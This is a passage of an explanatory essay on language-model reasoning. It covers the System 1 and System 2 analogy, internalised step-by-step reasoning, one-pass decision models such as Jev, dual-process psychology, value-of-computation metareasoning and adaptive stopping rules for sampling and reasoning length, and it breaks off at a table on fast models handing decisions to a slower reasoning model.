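The network trained on written steps that were gradually removed multiplied four-digit numbers with perfect accuracy. It computed products of digit pairs early, stored them and retrieved the ones it needed for each digit of the answer. A network trained only on answers scored under 1 percent, and a larger one did no better. Both learned the digits at the ends but never the middle ones, which depend on the most pairs. When Bai and colleagues added a training objective of predicting the running sum, s_k plus the carry, the smaller network reached perfect accuracy without training on written steps. It had been large enough to solve the problem, but ordinary training had not led it to the solution.

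*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing numbers as a single line of symbols. A network with 321 parameters can do long multiplication when the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid. What a machine can automate therefore depends on its training and on how the problem is represented, and engineers can change both.

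Gradual removal has limits. GPT-2 Small could not learn to multiply eleven-digit numbers without any working. With part of the working left in, it was right more than 70 percent of the time and four times as fast as with all of it. On the school mathematics problems, a larger model, Mistral 7B, scored 38 percent when trained on answers alone, 51 percent after gradual removal and 68 percent with written steps. Another model, Phi-3, gained only three points from gradual removal. The steps for word problems are probably harder to absorb because they differ from problem to problem, while the steps for multiplication are always the same.

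### How much reasoning happens without written steps?

Some researchers have replaced written steps with hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally. *SIM-CoT* (2025) describes two such methods. One trains the model only on its final answers, and the other trains it to match a whole chain of written reasoning. The paper's own method gives the model a target for every hidden step, which made training more stable. This fits the multiplication result, where the network needed an objective for the intermediate sums.

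The starting model matters too. *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues) found that reasoning models could compress their own reasoning into nearly direct answers and still solve hard problems, while the performance of ordinary language models collapsed when they had to rely on their own reasoning. Llama-2, which failed to absorb mathematics in Yu and colleagues' experiment, is an ordinary model.

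*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) compared models' answers before and after written reasoning. The reasoning changed the answer in 24 percent of cases for full reasoning models and 65 percent for models trained to imitate another model's reasoning. The imitating models had learned to use the steps but still depended on them. Earlier research had found little benefit from written reasoning on these tasks, so the figures may not hold for mathematics.

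The content of the steps may sometimes matter less than the extra computation they allow. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes models that solved complex problems while writing only dots, and others whose deeper layers still encoded the steps after researchers had replaced them with placeholders. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* that written steps are still crucial for tasks that build one result on another, such as long calculations.

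*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) reports that altering a single hidden state just before Llama 3.1 8B began its answer raised the accuracy of its direct answers from 46 to 85 percent across 25 tasks. Written reasoning reached 69 percent and used ten times as many tokens. But each question had its own alteration, calculated from the model's written reasoning on that question and the knowledge of which hidden states led to the right answer. The experiment shows that a single change to the model's hidden state is often enough for it to answer correctly without written reasoning. A model that had acquired the skill would have to do this on new questions without being given the answer.

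## Do reasoning language models think slowly in the human sense?

Yu and colleagues trained a model to answer without writing out its reasoning steps. They called the written steps System 2 and the direct answers System 1, and many AI researchers use the labels in the same way. Whether this comparison with human thinking holds depends on how language models come to reason in steps, and on whether human thought divides into two kinds.

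### How language models learned to write out steps

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token takes one pass through the network. The probability of a whole output y for an input x is

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

so every token depends on all the tokens before it. Once a model working out 12 × 34 has written 48 + 360, those numbers form part of the input to every later pass, and the model only has to add them. A model that answers directly has to reach 408 without this help.

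Researchers first obtained written reasoning steps by changing the prompt. In 2022, Wei and colleagues put a few worked solutions before the question, and Kojima and colleagues told the model to think step by step. *Reasoning on a Spectrum* (Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes several later methods. In one, the model answers many times and a program takes the most common answer. In another, Tree of Thoughts, the model proposes several next steps, rates them and backtracks from poor ones. Wang and Zhou obtained step-by-step reasoning without a special prompt by changing only how a program picks tokens from the model's predictions, so ordinary training had apparently already given the model some ability to reason in steps.

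Reasoning models get further training by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is the best-known open example. The method works roughly like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem.
2. A program checks each attempt, for example by comparing the final number with the known answer or by running code against tests, and gives it a reward.
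3. The training program compares each attempt with the others: advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.
4. It then adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely.

If two of eight attempts are right and a right answer earns 1, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Steps that tend to end in right answers become more common, though no one tells the model which steps to write.

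*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) points out that such rules take almost no resources to apply but work only when a program can verify the answer. Some researchers instead train a second model to score every step. In one study, this guided mathematical reasoning better than scoring only the outcome. Neither kind of training depends on dual-process theory.

### Which machines count as System 2?

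The System 1 and System 2 labels spread anyway. *From System 1 to System 2*, a 2025 survey by Li and colleagues, treats reasoning models as the result of a progression from the first to the second. Developers have also combined the two modes in one product. OpenAI's o3 has a setting for reasoning effort, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer with or without written reasoning.

Other authors divide machines into System 1 and System 2 differently. Roitman calls GPT-4, Claude and Llama "quintessential System 2 machines" because they write one token at a time, whether or not they reason first. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) applies the labels to programs that learn from rewards. Some of these plan ahead with a model of the world, while "model-free" ones look up an action for each situation.

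| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | a language model's direct answers | the same model's written steps |
| Bengio, as Roitman reports | most of deep learning | step-by-step reasoning, which needs a special architecture |
| Roitman | models that return a decision in one pass or a few | language models in general |
| Ashton and Franklin | model-free agents | agents that plan with a model of the world |

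A language model that replies "yes" when asked whether a message is safe is therefore System 1 for Yu and colleagues and System 2 for Roitman. This case is a problem for Roitman's own criterion, because if T tokens take T passes, a one-token reply takes a single pass, as do the models Roitman calls System 1.

Roitman presents the terms as an analogy for how a system computes and does not claim that networks reproduce human thought. This use is defensible, but it gives no reason to expect a machine classed as System 2 to share any other property of human deliberation.

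### One-pass "System One" models

In September 2026 TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that makes decisions without writing text. The company's founder introduced it as the first "System One Model" (Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*). A program sends Jev a "state", which can be any text or data, and a list of questions. *TypedBench* (2026) describes three types of question: a choice among up to 255 named options, a score on a scale of 2 to 10 levels, and a yes-or-no question, which the company calls a "noul". Jev answers all the questions in one pass and gives a probability for every possible answer.

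TypeSafe has not published Jev's design in full, but Roitman gives a general scheme for models of this kind. The network converts the input into lists of numbers, and a small final layer converts those into probabilities. For a choice, the layer gives each option i a score zᵢ and calculates

p(option i) = exp(zᵢ) / sum over all options j of exp(zⱼ)

Options with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

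Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), a page on a benchmark site, shows Jev sorting a support ticket from a customer whose payouts keep failing. Jev gave a probability of 0.97 that the ticket belonged with the billing team, 0.89 that the customer needed a reply today and 0.07 that the customer wanted a refund. On a four-level scale from "Calm" to "Angry", it gave "Frustrated" a probability of 0.66 and reported an average level of 2.34. If the levels run from 0 to 3, the other 0.34 must have gone to "Angry", since 0.66 × 2 + 0.34 × 3 = 2.34. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a conventional language model, gave the same four answers but no probabilities.

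Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and its output is free. Almeida puts conventional language models at $0.20 to $10 per million input tokens, with output about five times as expensive. Sorting a million tickets of 1,000 tokens each would cost $42 with Jev and $200 to $10,000 with conventional models, not counting their output.

The speed advantage depends on the comparison. Almeida reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and speeds 40 to 200 times those of equally capable language models on suitable tasks. In the ticket example, Jev took 0.45 seconds and Gemini took 1.38, about three times as long. The larger figures probably come from comparisons with models that write much longer replies.

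Almeida also says that Jev "can't" hallucinate. Jev cannot return an answer that is missing from the list, but it can still choose the wrong one, so the quality of its probabilities matters a great deal. TypeSafe calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. *UniJev* (2026) notes that the full recipe is unpublished, but several open imitations use scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Roitman gives the example of an email with a 70 percent chance of being spam. The expected score, where lower is better, is

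- 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for stating 0.7
- 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25 for stating 0.9
- 0.7 × (0.5 − 1)² + 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.25 for stating 0.5

A model trained on this score does best by stating the true probability, but it may not learn to do so. *TypedBench* reports that existing evaluations did not directly test whether these models are calibrated.

Roitman compares a single pass with asking a language model the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. Estimating the model's underlying probability to within 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence can take 97 attempts, and estimating it to within one point can take 9,604. This comparison overstates the case for one-pass models, because a language model that answers in one word has already computed probabilities for "yes" and "no", and a program with access to them can read them after one pass. Roitman's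 stronger objection is that language models learn these probabilities by predicting text, so the probabilities may be poor guides to how often an answer is right.

Jev is named after Kahneman's fast, automatic system, but it may be closely related to the models that Roitman calls System 2. *Bongard* (2026) cites an outside analyst, Hume, who inferred from Jev's behaviour that it uses the same basic type of network as most language models. *Bongard* also notes that one-pass networks can internalize step-by-step reasoning, as Deng and colleagues' network did with multiplication. A network may therefore produce in one pass an answer that a person could only work out slowly.

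Engineers can also use Jev as the fast part of a pair. *Bongard* describes a system in which a larger model plans what to do on a phone and Jev carries out the individual taps. The pair took less time and money than the larger model alone, but its success rate was slightly lower.

### Do people have two systems?

Psychologists disagree about whether the properties that Kahneman lists for fast and slow thinking occur together. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued that a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. For example, a goalkeeper who chooses to dive left acts quickly and on purpose, while a grudge can build up slowly without anyone deciding to hold it.

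David Melnikoff and John Bargh went further in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018). They argued that no one had shown that four properties of a mental process, whether it is intentional, controllable, conscious and efficient, vary together. Four yes-or-no properties allow 16 combinations, and the standard theory includes only two. Other critics prefer a single kind of process. According to Roitman, Magda Osman holds that the evidence fits one system whose properties vary by degree, while Arie Kruglanski and Gigerenzer hold that intuition and deliberation both follow rules, which differ in how complex they are and how easily they come to mind.

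Evans and Stanovich had answered the earlier critics in 2013 by narrowing the definition. They preferred the term "processes" to "systems", because "system" suggests a single coordinated mechanism. A Type 1 process runs automatically when triggered and doesn't need working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are currently thinking about. A Type 2 process needs working memory and lets people reason about imagined situations. Other features, such as speed and effort, are typical of each type but don't define it, so a fast deliberate act or a slow automatic one no longer refutes the theory. The theory also predicts less as a result, because a psychologist who knows that a process is Type 1 can no longer be certain that it is fast or prone to bias.

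De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, challenges a different assumption, exclusivity, which holds that intuition cannot produce some answers. De Neys illustrates it with two trays of marbles. One holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the other holds 100, nine of them red. People who want to draw a red marble often choose the larger tray, although it gives them a 9 percent chance instead of 10. On the usual account, intuition responds to the number of red marbles, and only deliberation can take the proportion into account.

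People who give the answer attributed to deliberation tend to take longer and to score higher on tests of cognitive ability, and time pressure or a second task often makes that answer rarer. But later studies and large replications often failed to find these effects, and pooled analyses suggest that any effect is very small. In one analysis of choices between helping oneself and helping others, restricting deliberation raised the share of generous choices by an average of only 3.1 percent.

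Researchers have also asked people to answer once under a deadline while holding something in memory, and then again with time to think. Many who end up with the right answer gave it the first time. Beucler and De Neys (2026), in *When fast is right and slow is wrong (rethinking intuition and deliberation)*, describe a related result. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", overlooking that it was Noah. They are less confident in this answer than in their correct answers to ordinary questions, even with almost no opportunity to deliberate.

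People often gain little from thinking more. Beucler and De Neys report that telling people to stop and think produces only small gains, and that paying them to be right does not help much and can make them worse. In their large meta-analysis, the most biased reasoners gained least from deliberation, and thinking for longer did little to help them correct their first answers.

These results undermine the idea that intuition makes the mistakes and deliberation corrects them, which is the usual reason engineers add a slow solver. Neither result rules out the distinction between intuition and deliberation, which De Neys keeps.

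### What starts slow thinking?

The psychologists Ben Newell, David Lagnado and David Shanks raised a puzzle about the most common version of dual-process theory, in which System 1 answers by default and System 2 steps in when there is a problem. If detecting the problem takes analysis, System 2 must already be running before it is triggered. Both systems could instead always run in parallel, but then people would put effort into slow thinking even when the fast answer was fine. Ashton and Franklin describe a compromise in which shallow monitoring is always on and starts deeper thinking only when it finds a conflict.

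In another version of the compromise, the signal comes from conflicting intuitions. *Increasing conflict between intuitions triggers deliberation* tests this idea on 263 people using modified versions of Tversky and Kahneman's personality sketches. Some sketches fitted one stereotype and others fitted two, and the proportions in the group (the base rate) supported one or the other. When more intuitions conflicted, people took longer, were less confident and gave more weight to the base rate.

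The result fits the theory, but response time is an indirect measure of deliberation. Newell and colleagues' objection applies here. A harder task may take longer because it needs more of the same processing, without a switch from one system to another.

Neither SOFAI nor Qwen3 explains how a person notices that a quick answer needs checking. SOFAI avoids the problem by having a separate metacognitive module examine every fast answer. Qwen3 avoids it more simply, by letting the developer or user turn reasoning on before the model receives a question.

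### One network, two modes

Qwen3 uses the same weights, the numbers fixed by training, whether it reasons first or answers directly. A long chain of reasoning adds more tokens, each produced by another pass through the same network. In this respect a reasoning model looks more like Osman's single system, in which slow thinking is more of the same process, than like two systems.

The match with Kahneman's properties of slow thinking is uneven:

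| Slow thinking in people | Written reasoning in a language model |
|---|---|
| takes longer | takes longer, because every token needs another pass |
| does one thing at a time | goes token by token, but can sample many attempts in parallel |
| takes effort, so a second task interferes with it | a second problem on another computer has no effect |
| can follow rules | can follow rules, but so can some direct answers, such as those of the multiplication network |
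| under the person's deliberate control | often controlled by a setting that someone else chooses |

The analogy is most likely to hold under Evans and Stanovich's narrower definition. The text that a model has written so far holds its intermediate results, much as working memory does for a person. But people can keep only a few items in mind, while a model can consult thousands of tokens on every pass, including when it answers directly. The model is therefore more like a person working with pencil and paper than one thinking hard without notes.

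Awareness is harder to compare. Wason and Evans found in an early study of logical reasoning that people often made up reasons for choices an automatic process had made, even though people seem to know their own reasons when they deliberate. A model's written steps are also unreliable evidence of how it reached its answer, since they sometimes have little effect on that answer.

#### Can training make a model intuitive or deliberate?

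Ziabari and colleagues tried to create the two styles directly. An expert chose ten heuristics and biases from Kahneman's book and wrote a question for each, with an intuitive and a deliberate answer. GPT-4o then expanded these to 2,000 questions, and the expert reviewed and revised about a fifth of the responses. Deliberate answers were much longer at first, so the researchers used GPT-4o to adjust the lengths to an average of 82 tokens for intuitive answers and 84 for deliberate ones.

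They trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to prefer either deliberate or intuitive answers and tested them on ten benchmarks. The models trained towards deliberate answers did better at arithmetic and symbolic tasks, such as tracking coin flips. Those trained towards intuitive answers did better at common-sense questions and gave shorter replies. Accuracy changed steadily across seven models trained on mixtures of the two, as the mixture shifted from one kind of answer to the other.

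The experiment is good evidence that no single style of answering is best for every task, but weaker evidence that the models acquired two kinds of thinking. One training question is whether the reader will ace an interview. The intuitive answer is a confident yes with a list of strengths, and the deliberate answer recommends thorough preparation. The answers are matched in length and differ in their advice and confidence, but neither is a fast or slow calculation. The models trained on deliberate answers also wrote longer responses in the tests, which alone might explain their better arithmetic. The smooth change across the mixtures again suggests a difference of degree.

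Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025), in *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, compared models with people more directly. They collected people's intuitive and deliberate judgements of whether one statement follows from another, with six possible answers from "absolutely must be false" to "absolutely must be true", and measured how closely language models reproduced the whole spread of answers. A short prompt for a direct answer, which many researchers treat as the machine version of System 1, was not enough to reproduce people's intuitive responses. Prompts describing different personalities produced a closer match, particularly after the researchers weighted the prompts to fit the human data. Some of the improvement probably came from fitting alone, although they tested the weights on questions not used in the fitting.

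#### Reasoning about other minds

If written reasoning worked like an all-purpose System 2, it should help with most hard problems. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to test nine models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. HiToM has stories with deceptive characters and questions about beliefs up to four levels deep (what one character thinks another thinks, and so on). ToMATO has conversations between role-playing agents, and ToMBench covers a broad range of mental states.

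Reasoning models won all five comparisons with related non-reasoning models on ToMBench and lost all five on ToMATO. On HiToM they won two and lost three. The Qwen3 results are the most informative, because the same weights produced both scores:

| Correct answers | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Qwen3-32B, direct | Qwen3-32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
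| ToMATO | 70.5% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 67.4% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

More reasoning sometimes lowered scores. On HiToM, o3's score fell from 83.8 percent at the lowest effort setting to 69.3 percent at the highest, although the setting made little difference on the other two benchmarks. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation causes models to fail on complex social problems.

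Part of the effect may come from the experimental set-up. The researchers limited responses to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is a little over 8,000 characters at roughly four characters per token of English text. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so some of these responses may have been cut off before reaching an answer. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose to 70.6 percent, well above both of its scores in the table. This fits their explanation that the model thought for too long, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the model had been cut off before it finished.

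The two modes also succeeded on partly different questions. Among the hardest HiToM questions, Qwen3-32B got 58 right in both modes, 49 only with reasoning and 39 only without. Choosing the better mode for each question would have yielded 146 right answers, compared with 107 for reasoning alone. Some of the difference is probably luck, because a model can guess multiple-choice answers correctly and a small change of prompt can alter its answers. Comparing two slightly different direct prompts would show how much is luck.

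Like the psychological research, these results count against the assumption that slower answers are better. The similarity does not show that the causes are the same. Gong and colleagues found that reasoning models did much better without multiple-choice options, and concluded that the models had been matching options instead of working out what the characters believed.

### If the psychology is wrong

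Ashton and Franklin warn computer scientists that psychology gives a two-part design no scientific validity, and that the distinction is only as useful as the advantages it brings. Likewise, a false theory of the mind can lead to a good machine. Dual-MP would be just as fast if psychologists gave up the idea of two systems, and AlphaZero's designers did not rely on that idea.

An engineer who gives up the theory loses a reason to expect a benefit before running the experiment, and particular design choices become harder to justify. If intuition can often produce the right answer, as De Neys argues, engineers have less reason to assume that hard problems should go to the slow solver, and more reason to improve the fast one. The research on conflicting intuitions suggests another design, in which a machine gets two quick answers by different methods and reasons at length only when they disagree.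 Engineers can test this design whether or not people think the same way.

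## How can a machine tell when to think and when to stop?

One rule for deciding when to think is to reason only when two quick answers disagree. SOFAI instead weighs the expected gain from its slow solver against the time the solver takes. Both rules rely on metacognition, and the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether language models are capable of it.

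### What is another moment of thought worth?

The value of computation puts a number on the decision to keep thinking. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it for AI programs in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). In the notation of De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, it is

VOC(c, b) = E[max U(a | b′) − max U(a | b)] − cost(c)

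Here c is a computation, b is what the agent believes now, and b′ is what it would believe after the computation. U(a | b) is the expected utility of action a given beliefs b, "max" gives the expected utility of the best action, and E averages over the results the computation might have. The agent should keep carrying out the computation with the highest value until no computation has a value above zero, and then act.

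Suppose a person has two job offers. Job A is worth 50 points to them, and job B seems to be worth 55. They have not yet considered job B's commute, which is equally likely to raise its value to 80 or lower it to 30. Working out the commute takes effort, which they count as a loss of 4 points. If the commute is good they will take job B at 80, and if it is bad they will take job A at 50, for an average of 65. That is 10 more than the 55 they expect from choosing job B now, so they should work out the commute, for a net gain of 10 − 4 = 6 points.

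The commute turns out to be good. A third look, at the pension, would move job B's value by 6 points, to either 86 or 74. Job B beats job A in both cases, so the pension cannot change the decision. The third look has a gain of zero and a net value of −4, so the person should stop.

Valuing one computation at a time can also make an agent stop too early. For example, a program might choose between two answers using a check that points to the right one 80 percent of the time. After one check, its answer has an 80 percent chance of being right. A second check would not help, because the program would keep its answer if the checks agreed and have no reason to prefer either answer if they disagreed. Two more checks, however, would raise the chance of being right to 89.6 percent, because the program could switch answers if both disagreed with the first. To account for this, the program would have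 to value whole sequences of checks, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly.

Simon had this kind of difficulty in mind when he objected that working out the return on further search is itself a hard calculation. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, reply that people don't make the calculation. On their definition, the resource-rational heuristic for a situation is the one that maximises

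E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the time and mental resources used]

among the heuristics that a human brain can carry out. Evolution, development and learning do most of the work of finding it, and the person only has to apply a simple rule. Satisficing can be such a rule. Andrew Caplin and colleagues showed that when information is costly, taking the first option above an adjustable standard is the best possible strategy for certain problems.

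Lieder and Griffiths present resource rationality as a method for generating hypotheses, and they think it is too early to say how resource-rational people are. They cite a finding that in simple perceptual judgements, such as whether more dots are moving left or right, people gather more evidence than would maximise their rewards. This goes against the common view that people think too little.

Psychologists took the idea of resource rationality from AI. In the 1980s and 1990s, AI researchers asked which program makes the best use of limited hardware, and psychologists later asked the same question about the brain. Engineers who now cite resource rationality as an inspiration from human psychology are partly reusing their own field's theory.

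### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A diner choosing between a curry and a salad can stop deliberating when one is far enough ahead. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a rule of this kind, the sequential probability ratio test, which updates the odds between two hypotheses after each observation and stops when the odds pass a limit set in advance. The diffusion model of quick human judgements works in much the same way, and Rafal Bogacz and colleagues showed in 2006 that no other procedure reaches a given accuracy faster in such judgements.

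Engineers use the same idea to decide how many answers to sample in self-consistency, a method that takes a language model's most common answer. *ConSol* (2025) reports that earlier studies typically sampled 40 or 64 answers per question, however easy the question was.

Suppose the model's answers vary between A and B, and the test compares two hypotheses: that it gives A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, or the reverse. Each A multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and each B divides them by the same number. If the odds start even and the program requires 95 percent certainty, it stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 for either hypothesis. A lead of three answers gives odds of 12.7 to 1 and a lead of four gives 29.6 to 1, so the program stops when one answer is four ahead, as it would after the sequence A, B, A, A, A, A.

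If the model does give A 70 percent of the time, this procedure picks A 96.7 percent of the time and needs 9.3 answers on average. A vote with a fixed number of answers would need 19 to match that accuracy.

*Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) uses a different stopping rule. After each answer, the program estimates the probability that the leading answer is the model's true majority answer, assuming at the start that every split is equally likely. The estimate is 97 percent at four votes to none and 94 percent at five to one. With a 95 percent threshold, the program would stop at four to none but continue at five to one. Wald's test in the example would stop at both scores because it assumes a 70 to 30 split.

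Later methods use more information from each answer. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) counts the model's confidence in each answer as well as the vote. Across five reasoning benchmarks, it needed 6.7 answers per question instead of 16, and its accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the full vote. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) uses the probabilities of all the possible answers from each attempt, so an attempt that splits 90 to 10 between two answers counts for more than one that splits 55 to 45.

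These rules all estimate the model's most likely answer, which *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) calls the mode, but they do not test whether that answer is right. If a model gives the same wrong answer 70 percent of the time, the program will settle on it as quickly as it would on a right answer given equally often.

### Spending less on easy questions

Sampling rules control how many answers a model writes. Controlling the length of each answer is harder, because many models reason at about the same length whatever the question. De Sabbata and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B wrote 221 tokens on questions that the base version could answer without reasoning and 222 on questions that it could not.

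They therefore built the value of computation into training. For a question x with a right answer y, a chain of reasoning z earned

reward = log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x) − 0.1 × (number of tokens in z)

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raised the probability of the right answer. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.8 adds log 16, or 2.8, points. The last term penalizes length. Taken literally, the formula subtracts 3 points for 30 extra tokens, which a chain could offset only by making the right answer 20 times as likely. Among chains that reach the right answer, the shortest would therefore nearly always score highest.

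The model wrote four chains for each question. The researchers trained it on the chains that scored above the average for that question, and repeated the process five times. This is the Expert Iteration loop from the Hex program, with a penalty for longer thinking. The training questions covered school science, common sense, school mathematics and logical deduction. The researchers compared this method with STaR, an earlier method that trains on every chain that reaches the right answer, regardless of length.

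The new method produced 23 percent fewer tokens than STaR with Llama 3.2 3B and 32 percent fewer with Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy was 1.6 to 2.7 points higher, which is within the margins of error. The lengths for hard and easy questions show whether the models learned to think selectively or only to think less:

| Average tokens of reasoning | Hard questions | Easy questions | Reduction on easy questions |
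|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model, STaR | 195 | 128 | 34% |
| 3B model, priced reasoning | 145 | 72 | 50% |
| 8B model, STaR | 202 | 130 | 36% |
| 8B model, priced reasoning | 139 | 89 | 36% |

The smaller model became more selective, but the larger one learned only to be briefer, cutting its reasoning by about 31 percent on both kinds of question. On a broad knowledge test outside the training topics, the larger model wrote 28 percent fewer tokens than with STaR and scored 36.4, compared with 40.2 with STaR. The difference in scores was again within the margins of error.

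These were small models from 2024, but reasoning models have the same fault on a larger scale. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *When2Think* that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,199 tokens per problem on the easiest of the five levels in MATH-500, a standard mathematics test. They call this overthinking. The opposite fault, underthinking, is giving up too early on a hard problem. Penalising length equally on all problems makes underthinking worse, so they set out to penalise it less on harder ones.

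Before training, a reference model attempts each problem several times. Its success rate, multiplied by 0.9, gives a number α, which is high for easy problems, and its average length gives τ, the usual number of tokens. The model in training then earns

reward = correct × (1 + δ × λ) − α

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and δ sets the size of a bonus for efficiency. The factor λ is 1 if the model answers directly, and exp(−α × tokens / τ) if it reasons first. A problem that the reference model always solves has an α of 0.9, so a correct chain of the usual length keeps 41 percent of the bonus and one a third as long keeps 74 percent. If the reference model solves a problem only one time in ten, α is 0.09, and a chain of the usual length keeps 91 percent. A wrong answer earns no bonus at all, however short it is. During training, the researchers also made half the attempts start in each mode, so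 that the model would not settle on one before trying both.

On MATH-500, the trained model reasoned on about a fifth of the easiest problems and more than 70 percent of the hardest. On the easiest level, its average response length fell from 1,199 tokens to 619, and 95.8 percent of its answers were right. On the hardest, it used 2,276 fewer tokens and kept its accuracy. This is good evidence that the model learned to match effort to difficulty.

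The paper's headline result is less persuasive. It comes from the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, and a problem counts as solved if any of three attempts is right. GSM-Plus, the other test in the table, contains altered school mathematics problems.

| | GSM-Plus: solved | GSM-Plus: tokens | AIME 2024: solved | AIME 2024: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mathematics model | 84.3% | 360 | 22.7% | 1,057 |
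| Starting model | 79.4% | 590 | 46.0% | 14,195 |
| DeepScaleR | 85.4% | 1,358 | 58.0% | 8,473 |
| When2Think | 85.7% | 1,052 | 56.0% | 10,236 |

When2Think scored 10 points higher on the AIME than its starting model, a gain of three problems, and used 28 percent fewer tokens. But DeepScaleR, trained on the same 40,000 problems with ordinary reinforcement learning, scored slightly higher with even fewer tokens. When2Think used its reasoning mode on every AIME problem, so choosing between modes played no part in the result. Most of the improvement probably came from further training in mathematics. On GSM-Plus, When2Think used more tokens than its starting model, and an ordinary model without long reasoning came within 1.4 points of its score with a third as many tokens.

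Researchers can also adjust a model's effort without retraining it, by changing its hidden states. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared a model's hidden states when prompted for an immediate answer and when prompted for careful work. Shifting the hidden states of Qwen3-30B along the difference between the two shortened its output by 28 percent, and its score on school mathematics rose from 81 to 88 percent. The researchers chose the level of effort, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could tell how much effort a question needed.

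#### Deciding by the type of step

A designer can sometimes decide in advance which steps need thought. In *DualSpec*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied research agents, which answer a question by repeatedly searching the web and opening pages. They removed the agent's reasoning before one type of action at a time and counted how many of 103 test questions it still answered correctly.

| Correct answers out of 103 | MiroThinker | Qwen3 |
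|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before every action | 65 | 30 |
| No reasoning before writing a search query | 59 | 24 |
| No reasoning before choosing a page to open | 66 | 29 |

The difference of six questions is small, but it appeared with both models. The researchers attribute it to uncertainty, since a vague goal allows many possible queries, which reasoning narrows down, whereas a list of search results offers only a few pages. The researchers also compare searching with System 2 and choosing a page with System 1. The practical finding does not depend on that comparison, because the model's own probabilities showed which type of action was more uncertain.

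### Calibration and sensitivity

When the steps do not fall into clear types, a machine needs some measure of its own confidence. Confidence can be good in two ways. It is calibrated if it matches how often the machine is right, and it is sensitive if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days. A forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity. Another, who says 60 percent before every wet day and 50 percent before every dry one, is perfectly sensitive but badly calibrated. A machine that hands off its least confident decisions needs only sensitivity, because only the order of its confidence scores matters. It also needs calibration if it weighs the expected gain from more thinking against the time or computation required, because it multiplies by the probabilities to calculate that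 gain.

The usual measure of sensitivity is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If a model's right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and its wrong ones 0.6 and 0.3, the right answer has higher confidence in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap in each band between the stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, and average the gaps.

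### A fast player that can ask for help

In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) tested how much these properties matter when a fast model plays the video game Doom and can call on a slow one. Every half second, the fast model reads a short text about the player's surroundings and picks a command, such as attacking an enemy, collecting an item, opening a door or going to the exit. The fast models were open "System One" models of the same kind as Jev.

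Bailo first asked the models 900 questions from 42 games that none of them had trained on. Six hundred questions asked for a command and 300 for a weapon. A rule-based program supplied the right answers, so "accuracy" means agreement with its rules. The table shows four models with similar accuracy on the command questions. In the last two columns, the fast model passes its least confident 30 percent of decisions to Qwen3.6, a reasoning model that was right 69 percent of the time on its own.

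| Fast model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy after passing on 30% | Gain over passing on a random 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
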